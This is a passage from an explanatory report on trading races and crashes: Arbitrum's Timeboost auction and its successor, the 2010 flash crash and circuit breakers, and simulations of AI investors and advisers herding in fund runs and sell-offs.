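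The auction shifts 19 from the traders to the platform. The traders together kept 20 without it and now keep less than 1. Society's gain is harder to see in the table. Fees for failed copies already went to the platform, so the 80 that traders spent before was not lost, as money spent on a redundant cable would be. The waste was the processing and congestion that the copies caused, which falls by about three quarters. In the more general version of the model, spending on speed can go to outside suppliers, and reducing it then saves more.

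The platform's income also depends on all five traders valuing the head start equally and bidding for it. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so the price falls to the minimum if there is no serious competing bid.

Capponi and Zhu also consider giving several traders the same head start. This can help when the head start is very short. If λ*T* is 0.01 in the example, one winner reduces the total to 64 copies and two winners reduce it to 58. But if λ*T* is 0.1, the total is 21 copies with one winner and 50 with two. The other three traders give up, and the two winners race each other, together spending half the prize, as any two equal contestants would.

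Capponi and Zhu show that adding winners can reduce racing when many traders compete. But their proof treats the number of winners as continuous and covers only a tiny increase above one, while a real auction has to go from one winner to two.

### Comparing Arbitrum with four other networks

Timeboost launched on 17 April 2025. Capponi and Zhu collected data from two months before the launch to two months after it, for Arbitrum and four networks that introduced nothing similar (Base, Optimism, Polygon and Avalanche). They looked for transactions with the same sender, recipient, amount and instructions that came within two seconds of each other, and counted every one after the first as a copy. Arbitrum averaged about 68,000 copies a day over the whole period.

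They then estimated how much Arbitrum changed relative to the other networks, accounting for lasting differences between networks and for events that affected all of them on the same day. They also controlled for each network's base fee and trading volume.

The number of copies on Arbitrum fell by 0.70 standard deviations (a measure of how much the number usually varies) relative to the other networks. Revenue rose by 0.71 to 0.73 standard deviations. In the paper's first version, the failure rate of traders without priority rose by 0.96 to 0.97.

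A second comparison uses only Arbitrum's data, and the sizes of the changes it finds are easier to interpret. After Timeboost launched, there were 44% fewer copies with controls for trading volume and Ethereum's fees, and 36% fewer with further controls for Arbitrum's fees and swings in the price of ether. Revenue was 2.4 times as high with the first set of controls and 1.8 times as high with the second. The failure rate of traders without priority rose by about 18 percentage points. These figures are less reliable estimates of Timeboost's effect because the comparison includes no other network to show what would have happened without it.

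Revenue here means only the fees from failed copies plus the auction payments, which began at the launch, and not everything Arbitrum earns. It increased because the auctions brought in more than the platform lost in fees for copies.

Capponi and Zhu also tested their method by pretending the launch happened on 2 April. They found a decline of 0.32 standard deviations, too uncertain to count as an effect. This test is weak because most of the days after the pretend launch also came after the real one. Judging by the two estimates together, Arbitrum had unusually many copies in the two weeks before Timeboost, which makes the later decline look larger. The decline would be about 0.55 standard deviations if measured against February and March alone, which is still substantial but comes from one network over two months.

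### Who bought the express lane

Messias and Torres (2025) followed Timeboost for much longer in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*. The updated version covers 494,608 auctions up to 13 April 2026. Three bidders won 99.74% of them: the trading firms Selini Capital and Wintermute, and Kairos, a service that resold access to the lane.

Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, had addressed the worry about monopoly in *Debunking Common Misconceptions About Timeboost*. It argued that a dominant player could not gain complete control because it would have to keep outbidding everyone else. Selini and Wintermute did bid against each other for most of the first year, and the auctions had raised about $7.1 million by mid-April 2026.

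Even then, the platform collected much less of the prize than in the model. Based on Messias and Torres' figures, the lane's users made about 5,580 ether from arbitrage, and its buyers paid about 2,390 ether for access, or 43% of that profit. The true share may be lower, because the study does not cover every exchange on Arbitrum. In the model, the top two bids are equal, but on Arbitrum winning bids were on average about two and a half times the price paid, so the runner-up usually valued the lane much less than the winner did.

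One reason for the difference is capital. A small trader complained on Arbitrum's governance forum that Wintermute had enough capital to make a huge number of trades in its minute, so the lane was worth more to Wintermute than to traders with less. The small trader argued that the only rational choice left was to stop bidding.

Bidders also had to guess how valuable the next minute would be. Messias and Torres report that Mamageishvili and colleagues found bidders did this badly. The winner usually had no use for the lane for most of that minute. On average, it used the lane in only 11% of the blocks, the groups of transactions that Arbitrum publishes four times a second.

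Of the 48.5 million transactions sent through the express lane, 30% failed. Messias and Torres conclude that Timeboost moved spam into the lane instead of eliminating it. Across the whole network, though, the failure rate fell from 13.8% before the launch to 12.6% after it. So there may well have been fewer copies overall, as Capponi and Zhu found, despite the failures in the lane.

The failures are still hard to reconcile with the model, which predicts that a trader with a head start wins more often. Capponi and Zhu reported in the first version of their paper that copies sent through the express lane failed more often than ordinary ones. They suggested that auction winners may have overestimated their advantage.

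The drop in copies may also have a different cause from the one in the model. Buyers used the lane mainly to trade on price differences between Arbitrum and outside exchanges. According to Capponi and Zhu, bots in these races usually keep updating one transaction, which leaves no failed copies on record, so recorded copies should come from other races, such as those over price gaps within Arbitrum. But Wintermute, which sent more than half of all express-lane transactions, took no part in arbitrage within Arbitrum. When it held the lane, the bots competing over those gaps all faced the same 200-millisecond delay, so they had as much reason to send copies as before.

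### When the rivals shared a lane

Kairos bought the lane for whole minutes and sold access one transaction at a time, which suited traders who needed it only occasionally. In February 2026 it added a dedicated service for trading against outside exchanges. Selini and Wintermute began to use the service and bid less often in the main auction. From 13 February, Kairos won 91% of rounds on average.

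The weekly average price of a round fell from between $10 and $30 to less than $6. The traders still wanted priority, but Arbitrum's two largest bidders no longer competed with each other, and a second-price auction needs competition to raise money. Offchain Labs' argument that a dominant player must keep outbidding its rivals stopped applying once the rivals became that player's customers.

The race also continued inside the lane. Kairos had the highest failure rate of the main winners, at 41%. In one case that Messias and Torres replayed, it sent six transactions and only the first two succeeded, although each of the six would have succeeded on its own. The four that failed earned Kairos nothing. The model with several winners would predict this, since traders who share a head start still have to race one another and have little reason to hold back when failures are free.

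Offchain Labs responded by announcing that from 27 April it would recalculate the minimum price every round, partly to increase the DAO's revenue (*Announcement of Dynamic Reserve Price Change*, 2026). A higher minimum is a sensible defence against weak competition, but it also shows that the platform now had a financial interest in the value of priority.

That interest can conflict with ending the race, as it can at stock exchanges that sell fast connections. In the model with one winner, a longer head start serves both goals, because it reduces the number of copies and raises the platform's income. But the platform earns nothing from a change that makes being first worthless, such as a batch auction that removes sniping. It could also earn more by slowing everyone who doesn't pay. There is no sign that Offchain Labs did this, since Arbitrum's delay was still 200 milliseconds when Timeboost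 ended.

### Back to bidding with fees

Offchain Labs proposed abolishing Timeboost in *Constitutional AIP* (2026), which said that few traders took part because they had to build special tools and bid ahead of time. The express lane also shut out a newer type of exchange program that needs to update its prices cheaply and often. It can't do that when one trader controls priority for a minute.

Revenue was another reason. Entropy, which had studied Timeboost with Offchain Labs, estimated in the discussion of the proposal that income had fallen to about $2 million a year. It also found that 87% of arbitrage within Arbitrum and about 98% of loan liquidations bypassed the lane. Timeboost captured 1.74% of the revenue from arbitrage within Arbitrum, compared with 7.34% for Base and 28.83% for Ethereum on their own networks.

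The DAO approved the change, and the new system has been running on the main network since 23 September 2026, according to Arbitrum's *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61* (2026). Arbitrum's *Introduction to PGA (Priority Gas Auctions)* explains how it works. The sequencer collects transactions for 125 milliseconds, then handles them in order of the extra fee each sender offers, highest first. If two fees are equal, the transaction that arrived earlier goes first. Transactions left waiting move up the queue after each round, so users who pay no extra fee still get through.

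A trader can now bid for an opportunity it has already seen, without having to predict what the next minute will bring. Each sender pays its own bid, and 97% of the money goes to the DAO. Some members feared that bots would see other users' transactions and trade ahead of them, as they had on Ethereum. Offchain Labs replied that transactions would stay private until the sequencer had ordered them.

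Under the new rules, as in a frequent batch auction, a small lead in speed rarely matters within a round. By the earlier calculation, a lead of one millisecond would matter for less than 1% of news. But the trades in a round still happen one after another instead of all clearing at one price. Whoever is first gets the outdated quote, so bots have to bid for first place.

The bids may not stop bots from sending copies either. Base already processed transactions with higher fees first during Capponi and Zhu's study, and it averaged 217,000 copies a day, three times as many as Arbitrum, though it may also have been busier. Capponi and Zhu cite evidence that bots on such networks often send copies rather than raise their fees. When several bots offer no extra fee, the transaction that arrives first is processed first, so each additional copy gives a bot another chance to be first.

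## The 2010 flash crash: what trading halts can and cannot do

Circuit breakers pause or limit trading during sudden crashes, which batch auctions, speed bumps and Arbitrum's express lane are not meant to handle. The United States redesigned its circuit breakers after 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes, with no news to explain it. The evidence from that day comes from real markets, where people traded alongside programs designed by people.

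### From a large sale to a crash

Investors were already nervous that afternoon because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned against a further fall. These were the Chicago futures that trading firms raced to trade against the New York fund.

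It left the selling to a program. The program aimed to sell contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the official account by the American derivatives and stock market regulators.

Trading volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb. Suppose the fund sells 100 contracts to one fast firm, which sells them to a second, which sells them to a third. The exchange records 300 contracts traded, although the same 100 still need a lasting buyer. Because the program sells in proportion to volume, it then sells another 27 contracts instead of 9.

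Something like this happened on a large scale. *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), by CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, puts volume at about 74,000 contracts in the five minutes from 2:30 and 248,000 in the five minutes from 2:40. Selling 9% of that volume meant selling about 1,300 contracts a minute at first and 4,500 a minute later. According to the official report, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before trading paused, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

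Meanwhile, buy orders in the future's order book had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts by 2:45:28, less than 1% of the amount that morning. At 4,500 contracts a minute, the fund's program alone could have used them up in 14 seconds.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:42 | The future begins its steepest fall, losing nearly 5% in three and a half minutes |
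| 2:45:28 | The future reaches its low of 1,056 points, and the exchange pauses trading in it |
| 2:45:33 | Trading in the future resumes |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade at one cent |
| 2:55 | The future is back where it was before the steepest fall |
| 3:08 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

The worst prices for individual shares came after the futures contract had begun to recover. Many trading firms' programs had stopped while staff checked whether the prices they were receiving were real. When falling prices then triggered ordinary investors' standing orders to sell, there were almost no buyers. Accenture shares fell from about $40 to one cent in a minute or two. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

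### What the fastest traders did

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every trade in the futures contract on the day of the crash and the three days before it, using confidential records that identified each account. They classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders because these traded most often while holding few contracts for long. Those 16 accounted for about 34% of trading volume on the three earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash.

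The 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower firms that traded in a similar way held at most 1,500. In the minutes before the pause, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers wanted. The firms that normally stand between buyers and sellers could not have held that many, even if none had left the market.

Most of the difference went to traders who bought the futures contract and sold shares or funds against it. This arbitrage normally keeps prices in Chicago and New York together, and here it spread the selling from Chicago to New York.

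Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. Yet Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in how these traders' holdings moved with prices while the market was falling, though they did find a change for the slower firms. Programs can therefore add to a crash by doing what they do every day, which makes it hard for a regulator to spot the danger by looking for unusual behaviour.

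On the three ordinary days, the 16 accounts' trading was consistent with sniping. They made 34% of all purchases that traded immediately against a waiting offer, but 58% of those that took the last 100 contracts before the price rose and 15% of those just after the rise. The records did not include unfilled orders, so the researchers could not observe races directly, as other researchers later did in London.

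### The dispute over causes

The official report attributed the crash to a fund's large sale, carried out clumsily in an already fragile market. Kirilenko and colleagues' findings support this explanation, but they are not fully independent evidence because the report drew on an early version of their paper. CME Group objected that the sale was a genuine hedge for part of the fund's $75 billion portfolio. That is compatible with the report, since a sale with a legitimate purpose can still overwhelm the market.

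In 2015 American prosecutors named another possible contributor to the crash, Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. He had been spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders he intended to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his orders on the day of the crash were worth between $170 million and more than $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of the sell orders in the book. His program changed them more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders.

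But he had cancelled those orders by 2:40, about two minutes before the steepest fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a different paper with the same main title, found that orders as far from the best price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They judged it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, though they could not rule out that some programs had reacted to his orders. Fortune (2016) reported that a British judge who allowed his extradition also doubted that most of the blame could be put on him. Sarao cooperated with the American authorities and received a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

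A third explanation is that arbitrage between venues broke down before prices collapsed, leaving sellers in each venue to depend on the buyers there. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) present what they call suggestive evidence for this. Yueshen wrote in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the first shares to lose their arbitrage links were also the first to crash. At one point the futures contract was more than 1% cheaper than the fund that tracks the same index. Menkveld and Yueshen estimated that the large seller lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by trading in such conditions.

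These explanations overlap, and we cannot rerun the day to separate their effects. The large sale is the best supported explanation, but it does not fully explain the crash. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 while the price was recovering, so the presence of buyers mattered at least as much as the size of the sale.

### Five seconds in Chicago

The pause at 2:45:28 came from a safeguard against chains of stop orders. A stop order to sell takes effect once the price falls to a chosen level, and executing it can push the price down far enough to trigger the next one. Suppose the future last traded at 1,062 and a chain of these orders would take it to 1,055. The exchange allowed a move of at most six points, so it would stop matching orders before the chain was complete.

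For five seconds, traders could send, change and withdraw orders, but nothing traded. The exchange then held an auction to find a new price and went back to continuous trading, so the pause was in effect a single five-second batch auction.

A pause can help because the people and programs that would buy are often slower than those selling. If a price falls 5% in a few seconds, a pension fund may consider it a bargain but need several minutes to place an order. Without a pause, the price could keep falling, setting off more stop orders and scaring away more buyers. A pause lets the slower orders accumulate. It also gives firms time to check their data before they trade on it.

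A program can do this in five seconds, but a person can hardly decide to buy in that time. If the pause ended the crash, it probably did so by bringing back programs and orders people had already prepared.

CME Group argued that its safeguard worked very well because the price turned at exactly that moment. The timing is striking, but this is one case, and Aldrich and colleagues found another event at nearly the same time. Reports of trades in the New York fund had been reaching the market later and later since the crash began. Once they were 90 seconds late, the data feed started to label them as delayed, and the recovery followed. Traders may have returned because they could again tell old prices from new ones, an explanation Aldrich and colleagues called preliminary. The pause may also have allowed the data to catch up, in which case both events mattered.

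### Today's rules

In 2010 trading halted across the whole stock market only if the Dow fell by 10%, so the flash crash, a fall of about 9%, did not trigger a halt. New thresholds took effect in 2013, based on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. The table shows them for an index that closed at 6,000.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Index level in the example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
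| 7% | 5,580 | All American share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | 5,220 | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The first two thresholds do not apply after 3:25 p.m., because the market closes at 4:00. The 2010 crash would have triggered the first threshold, a 7% fall. The market reached that threshold on four days in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

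A second rule, called Limit Up-Limit Down, sets a price band for each share. For most large companies, trades must stay within 5% of the share's average price over the previous five minutes. Smaller companies generally have a band of 10%, and the bands are wider for very cheap shares and near the close.

Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $40 over the past five minutes. No exchange may trade them below $38 or above $42. If sellers push the best offer down to $38, buyers have 15 seconds to take all the shares on offer at that price. If they do, trading continues. Otherwise, the exchange where the share is listed pauses trading on all exchanges for at least five minutes, then reopens it with an auction.

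This rule would have kept Accenture from falling to one cent in a couple of minutes. It would not prevent a slower decline, because the band follows the price. If the average drops to $38.50, the lower limit becomes about $36.58, and the share can keep falling without a trading pause as long as buyers take the shares offered at each limit.

### Rushing to sell before the halt

The prospect of a trading halt gives anyone who needs to sell a reason to sell sooner. Suppose the market is down 6.5%, a 7% fall would halt trading for 15 minutes, and an investor has to raise cash within ten minutes. If the halt comes first, the investor can't sell in time and may face a lower price afterwards. Selling now is safer, but if many investors reason this way, their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

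The clearest example is the market-wide circuit breaker that China introduced in January 2016. A 5% fall in an index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. On 4 January, the first day under the rule, the index fell 5%, and within minutes of trading resuming, the loss reached 7%. On 7 January the index passed both thresholds in the first half-hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

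Bad economic news was also pushing Chinese shares down, so the rule was not the only cause of the fall. But its thresholds were only two percentage points apart, which gave investors a strong reason to sell as soon as the first pause ended. The American thresholds are six and seven points apart.

Studies of individual shares differ on how common the magnet effect is. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, found that Taiwanese share prices rose faster as they approached their daily upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower limit. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, did not find the effect on the Spanish exchange, where reaching a limit led to a short auction. A trader has less reason to fear a five-minute wait than being unable to trade until the next day, so a brief pause probably attracts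 less early selling.

### When one market stops and another does not

A halt can also push orders to trading venues that remain open. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices were moving too fast, but other exchanges did not have to follow. It slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 p.m., and the stock reached its low elsewhere 83 seconds later. Accenture traded at one cent 104 seconds after the exchange slowed trading in its shares.

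CME Group suggested that orders had moved to venues with fewer buyers. It had an interest in blaming the stock exchanges, and its third example, the manufacturer 3M, does not fit because 3M's shares reached their low almost five minutes before New York slowed trading in them. Buyers were disappearing everywhere that afternoon, so the slower trading in New York may have worsened the crash without being its main cause.

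The new price bands apply on all exchanges, which removes this gap. But they still apply to each share and fund separately, which caused trouble on 24 August 2015. Chinese shares had fallen sharply overnight, and American shares opened much lower. The SEC later counted 1,278 pauses that day in 471 shares and funds, including 327 funds and similar products. The S&P 500 never fell by 7%, so there was no market-wide halt.

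A fund that holds shares normally trades at close to their combined value, because trading firms buy the fund and sell the shares when the fund becomes too cheap. This is difficult when some of the shares are not trading and nobody is sure what they are worth, and impossible when trading in the fund itself is paused. On 24 August 2015, many firms stopped making these trades. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by about 26% at its lowest point, while a rival fund that tracks the same index fell by about 8%.

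The pauses did not cause the initial fall, and many shares had been slow to open that morning, which also left traders without reliable prices. But the pauses, which were meant to give buyers time, interrupted trades that would have brought many prices back into line. Halting all trading at once avoids this problem, though it prevents sound trades as well as panicked ones.

The same problem would arise in a market for computing power. If one marketplace paused because prices were jumping, AI agents could send their requests to another within a second, and prices there would jump too. A pause would work better if the marketplaces agreed beforehand to pause together.

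### Testing halts in simulated markets

Simulations allow researchers to run the same market with and without a halt. *Market Stability vs. Market Resilience*, by Sandrine Jacob Leal and Mauro Napoletano (2016), simulates an order book with 10,000 slow traders and 100 fast ones. The slow traders acted at set times and switched between following trends and trading on their estimate of the asset's value. The fast ones acted when the price moved enough and could cancel their orders quickly. The researchers ran 50 simulations for each rule, each covering 1,200 one-minute trading sessions. They counted a flash crash when the price fell by at least 5% and recovered within 30 minutes.

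| Rule | Flash crashes | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time before a fast trader may cancel an order | Fewer | Longer |
| Fee for cancelling orders | Fewer | Longer |
| Tax on trades | Fewer | Longer |
| Halt before a trade that would move the price too far | None | – |
| Halt after the price has moved too far | No reduction in volatility | Longer |

Fast traders helped cause the crashes in this market but also helped end them, so rules that held these traders back slowed recovery. The early halt was bound to succeed to some extent, because it blocks the trades that would make up a crash. The Chicago safeguard and the American price bands both work this way, whereas a market-wide halt takes effect after prices have fallen.

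The minimum order lifetime made crashes rarer in this simulation, although Budish expects it to make everyday sniping worse.

A simulation by Bank of England staff produced more favourable results for halts that come after a fall. In *The deeds of speed*, Kårvik, Noss and colleagues (2018) modelled five types of trader in a market set up to resemble pound-dollar trading. Two types were market makers, who posted quotes, and the other three traded against those quotes for different reasons.

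When all five types of trader could trade about equally often, prices stayed stable, even though some of their strategies tended to amplify price movements. In a second version, some traded much more often than others, and flash crashes appeared. When the price fell, the fast market makers withdrew their quotes for fear that others knew more than they did, while other fast traders sold. The price collapsed before the slow traders, who had a view of what the currency was worth, could step in to buy. A large order alone was not enough to cause a crash. Crashes became more common as the gap in speed widened, and trading halts made them rarer and smaller.

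Kårvik and colleagues attribute that benefit to the slow traders, who could see during a halt that the price was too low and have buy orders ready when trading resumed. The two simulations probably disagree about late halts because they make different assumptions about who is ready to buy after one. This is also uncertain in a real crash, because a halt gives buyers time to act but doesn't ensure that there are any.

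Neither simulation could reproduce the two failures seen in real markets. Each had a single order book, so orders could not move to another market, and the traders followed rules that did not include selling early to avoid a halt. AI agents that learn from experience might discover that tactic, and a group of AI investors that sell together could trigger a halt sooner.

### The race between halts

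The Chicago safeguard responded to moves of more than six index points. The typical arbitrage opportunity between Chicago and New York was worth about 0.08 points, 1/75 of that threshold, and firms continued to race for those opportunities in 2011. Similarly, the band around a $40 share extends $2 each way, while the average London race was worth half the smallest possible price move per share, which would be half a cent for the $40 share.

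A circuit breaker can limit the damage from a crash without reducing the daily reward for speed. The four market-wide halts in March 2020 lasted an hour in total, and during the rest of that month's trading, the first trader to reach an outdated quote could still trade on it. When prices approach the threshold for a halt, the prospect of one may even increase the reward for speed, because sellers who act first get out and the rest have to wait.

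## Simulated AI investors: the race to withdraw

Investors can also race to leave a fund. A mutual fund pools people's money to buy assets and lets investors redeem their shares for cash. If the fund has to sell assets cheaply to raise that cash, the investors who stay bear the loss, so each investor does better by leaving before the others.

Two recent studies simulated AI investors under this kind of pressure, without using real money. One, published by the European Central Bank (ECB), gave the decision to learning algorithms and to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The other modelled AI financial advisers as programs that follow fixed rules.

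### Why leaving early pays

Suppose ten investors each own one share of a fund that holds $100 of assets. The fund pays $10 to anyone who redeems, but it gets only 80 cents per dollar of assets when it sells in a hurry. Paying one investor $10 therefore uses up $12.50 of assets.

| Investors who leave | Assets the fund sells | Left for each investor who stays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $10.00 |
| 2 | $25 | $9.38 |
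| 4 | $50 | $8.33 |
| 6 | $75 | $6.25 |
| 8 | $100 | $0 |

If all ten try to leave, the first eight get $10 each and the last two get nothing.

Now suppose the assets will gain 10% over the next year if the fund can keep them. An investor who stays will have $11 if everyone else stays, $10.31 if two others leave and $9.82 if three do. So staying beats taking $10 now only if the investor expects at most two others to leave. If enough investors expect a run, they cause one even though the fund's assets are sound, much as depositors do in a bank run.

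Most real mutual funds give everyone who redeems on the same day the same price, so investors gain by leaving a day before others, not a microsecond before. In effect, these funds already handle redemptions in daily batches. This doesn't end the race, because investors in later batches still bear the costs of earlier redemptions.

### Two kinds of AI investor

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play a simplified game of this kind. Each agent decided for itself whether to redeem its shares in a mutual fund. The researchers varied the fundamentals, the economic conditions that determine how much the fund is likely to repay.

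Economic theory divides the fundamentals into three ranges. Below a lower cut-off, the fund fails whatever investors do, so they should all redeem. Above an upper cut-off, it could survive even if everyone redeemed, so nobody should. Between the two, everyone may stay or everyone may leave, in either case because they expect the others to do the same. The ten-investor fund is in this middle range.

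Some of the agents used Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning that stands in for the learning systems common in algorithmic trading. The others were language models, which read a description of the situation and reasoned about what to do.

When fundamentals were strong, all the Q-learners redeemed and none of the language models did. The Q-learners coordinated almost perfectly on an outcome that was bad for all of them, unlike learning algorithms that collude on prices, which all benefit. When fundamentals were in the middle range, some language models redeemed and others stayed, although they were identical and had the same instructions.

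### Why the learners ran

A Q-learner keeps an estimate of what each action is worth and adjusts it after every result. Suppose redeeming always pays 8. Staying pays 12 unless the fund defaults, in which case it pays nothing. The fund defaults one time in ten, for reasons unrelated to the other investors. Staying is the better choice because it pays 10.8 on average.

Suppose also that the agent has learned this value correctly and moves its estimate 30% of the way towards each new result. After one default, its estimate for staying falls from 10.8 to 7.56, which is less than 8, so the agent starts to redeem. Its estimate then remains too low because it no longer finds out what staying would have paid.

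Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. Anand and colleagues found that it explains the runs. Each default an agent experienced in training made staying look worse, while redeeming always brought a small but certain return. Q-learners occasionally try the other action during training, which could correct the mistake. But if most other agents have already begun to redeem, an agent that tries staying may lose money again, this time because of the run.

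### Why the language models disagreed

The language models did not learn from repeated losses, so the risk of default did not change their behaviour. Their decisions depended on what they expected the other investors to do. Anand and colleagues used another language model to identify each investor's expectation from its written reasoning. As fundamentals improved, more investors expected the others to stay, and fewer redeemed.

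In the middle range, neither the instructions nor theory gave the models a reason to prefer one expectation over the other, so they arrived at different answers.

The researchers then gave each investor its own slightly inaccurate reading of the fundamentals. This made the language models' expectations more alike and led them to take the same action. In theory, this happens because an investor with a very bad reading leaves regardless of what it expects others to do. One with a slightly better reading knows that others have probably seen worse ones and will leave, so it leaves too. Similarly, an investor with a very good reading stays, and one with a slightly worse reading stays because it expects others to do so. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cut-off, which replaces the range of fundamentals in which either outcome was possible.

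This makes a run easier to predict but not necessarily less likely, because all investors with readings below the cut-off withdraw together. The private readings had no effect on the Q-learners, which still acted on what they had learned from past payoffs.

### Safety rules that sell together

AI investors can also sell at the same time without thinking about one another. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated AI advisers that check the market every day and trade for their clients. The simulation used the daily returns of 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022. It had no fund that paid early leavers in full, so it shows how sales come to happen at the same time but not how investors respond to a reward for leaving first.

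In Kohli's model, the advisers' decisions coincide for three reasons. The advisers use the same market data and risk formulas. They run on a few companies' AI models, which tend to produce similar judgments. And their automatic safety rules trigger sales for many clients at once. Half of the advisers reduce a client's holdings when the market becomes too volatile, and 30% halve them after a loss of more than 15%.

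Each rule makes sense for a single client, but the sales it triggers push prices down, which can trigger the rules for other clients. Suppose every 1% fall leads to sales that lower prices by another 0.5%. That 0.5% fall then leads to one of 0.25%, and so on, for a total fall of 1%/(1 − 0.5), or 2%. If each 1% fall led to another 0.8%, the total would be 5%. The feedback in Kohli's full simulation was much weaker, because the more the advisers had already sold, the less each further sale moved the price.

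When the advisers managed 5% of the market, their trading lowered the market by at least 1.41% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. Kohli compared them with older automated advisers that had the same opinions but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The worst falls caused by the AI advisers were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large, depending on their share of the market, though these estimates are imprecise.

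Dividing clients equally among ten AI providers had almost no effect on these market-wide falls, because advisers with similar opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, whereas the safety rules moved it out of shares altogether. The number of providers did matter when an error affected only one of them. A false piece of bad news lowered the market by 1.05% when it reached only the largest provider, with 80% of clients, but by 0.19% when it reached only one of ten equal providers.

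Kohli also replayed past crises with AI advisers managing 10% of the market. The advisers deepened the fast crash of 2020 by 8.6 percentage points. In 2008 they made the low slightly less severe, because they sold early and started buying again before prices reached the bottom.

### Spreading sales over time

Making the advisers sell more slowly would reduce measured volatility but not clients' losses. Suppose a sale would lower the price by 5% if it happened in one day. Formulas for volatility add up the squares of daily price changes, so one fall of 5% counts as 25, while five falls of 1% count as 5 in total. Spreading the sale over five days therefore reduces its effect on measured volatility by 80%. But clients still lose 5%, which triggers a rule that responds to losses just as before.

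Kohli proves this for a simplified market in which each sale changes the price permanently. The full simulation, where that effect fades and buyers gradually return, gave nearly the opposite result.

| Safety rule that all advisers use | Selling over five days | Giving clients different thresholds and formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Sell when volatility is high | Worst falls 19% smaller | Worst falls 65% smaller |
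| Sell after a large loss | Worst falls 34% smaller | No clear effect |

Under the volatility rules, advisers mostly reacted to real market turbulence, which slower selling could not remove. Giving them different thresholds helped because they no longer all reacted on the same day. The loss rule caused large, sudden sales. Spreading these out gave buyers time to return, so clients lost less and fewer reached the loss threshold. In the main simulation, which mixed the two rules, selling over five days made the worst falls 24% smaller.

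However, Kohli's simulation slowed down every adviser at once. A company that slowed down alone would sell most of its clients' shares after its rivals had already pushed the price down. It would then have the same incentive to resume selling immediately that a trading firm has to break a truce on speed. A rule that applied to every company might prevent this, even though a voluntary promise would not.

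### A halt that reads pooled totals

Kohli also proposes a limit on the advisers' combined trading. It is triggered by how much the advisers are trading in the same direction, rather than by prices, as a circuit breaker is. In the main version, once their combined trades reach 20% of normal daily volume, the limit caps them at 10%. On its own, the cap made the worst falls 35% smaller and was in force on about 15% of days. When slower selling and varied thresholds were added, the worst falls were 63% smaller and the cap was needed on only 0.7% of days.

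No company can see the combined total, and none wants to reveal its clients' trades, but together they can calculate the total without revealing those trades. Suppose three companies are selling $40 million, $25 million and $15 million of shares. They first agree on secret numbers that add up to zero, such as +30, −10 and −20. Each adds its number to its sales, so they report 70, 15 and −5. The regulator learns that the total is $80 million but not how much each company is selling. Kohli's version also adds a small random error to the total, so that nobody can work out what any one client did.

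With ten million clients, the added error did no harm. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the error triggered the cap on an extra 23% of days and made the cap considerably less effective.

The simulated advisers could not anticipate the cap, so the results leave out the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt. A cap that let the earliest orders through would create a new speed race. Sharing the permitted amount in proportion to order size would avoid that, but agents might then ask to sell more than they wanted.

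### How close are autonomous traders?

Bank of England officials take seriously the possibility that AI agents could sell together, but do not describe it as already happening. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Breeden warned that this could change quickly, and that agents responding alike to the same triggers could make a market under stress more volatile. The Bank is experimenting with simulations, together with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden said that this work could also explore whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or a kill switch for faulty AI models.

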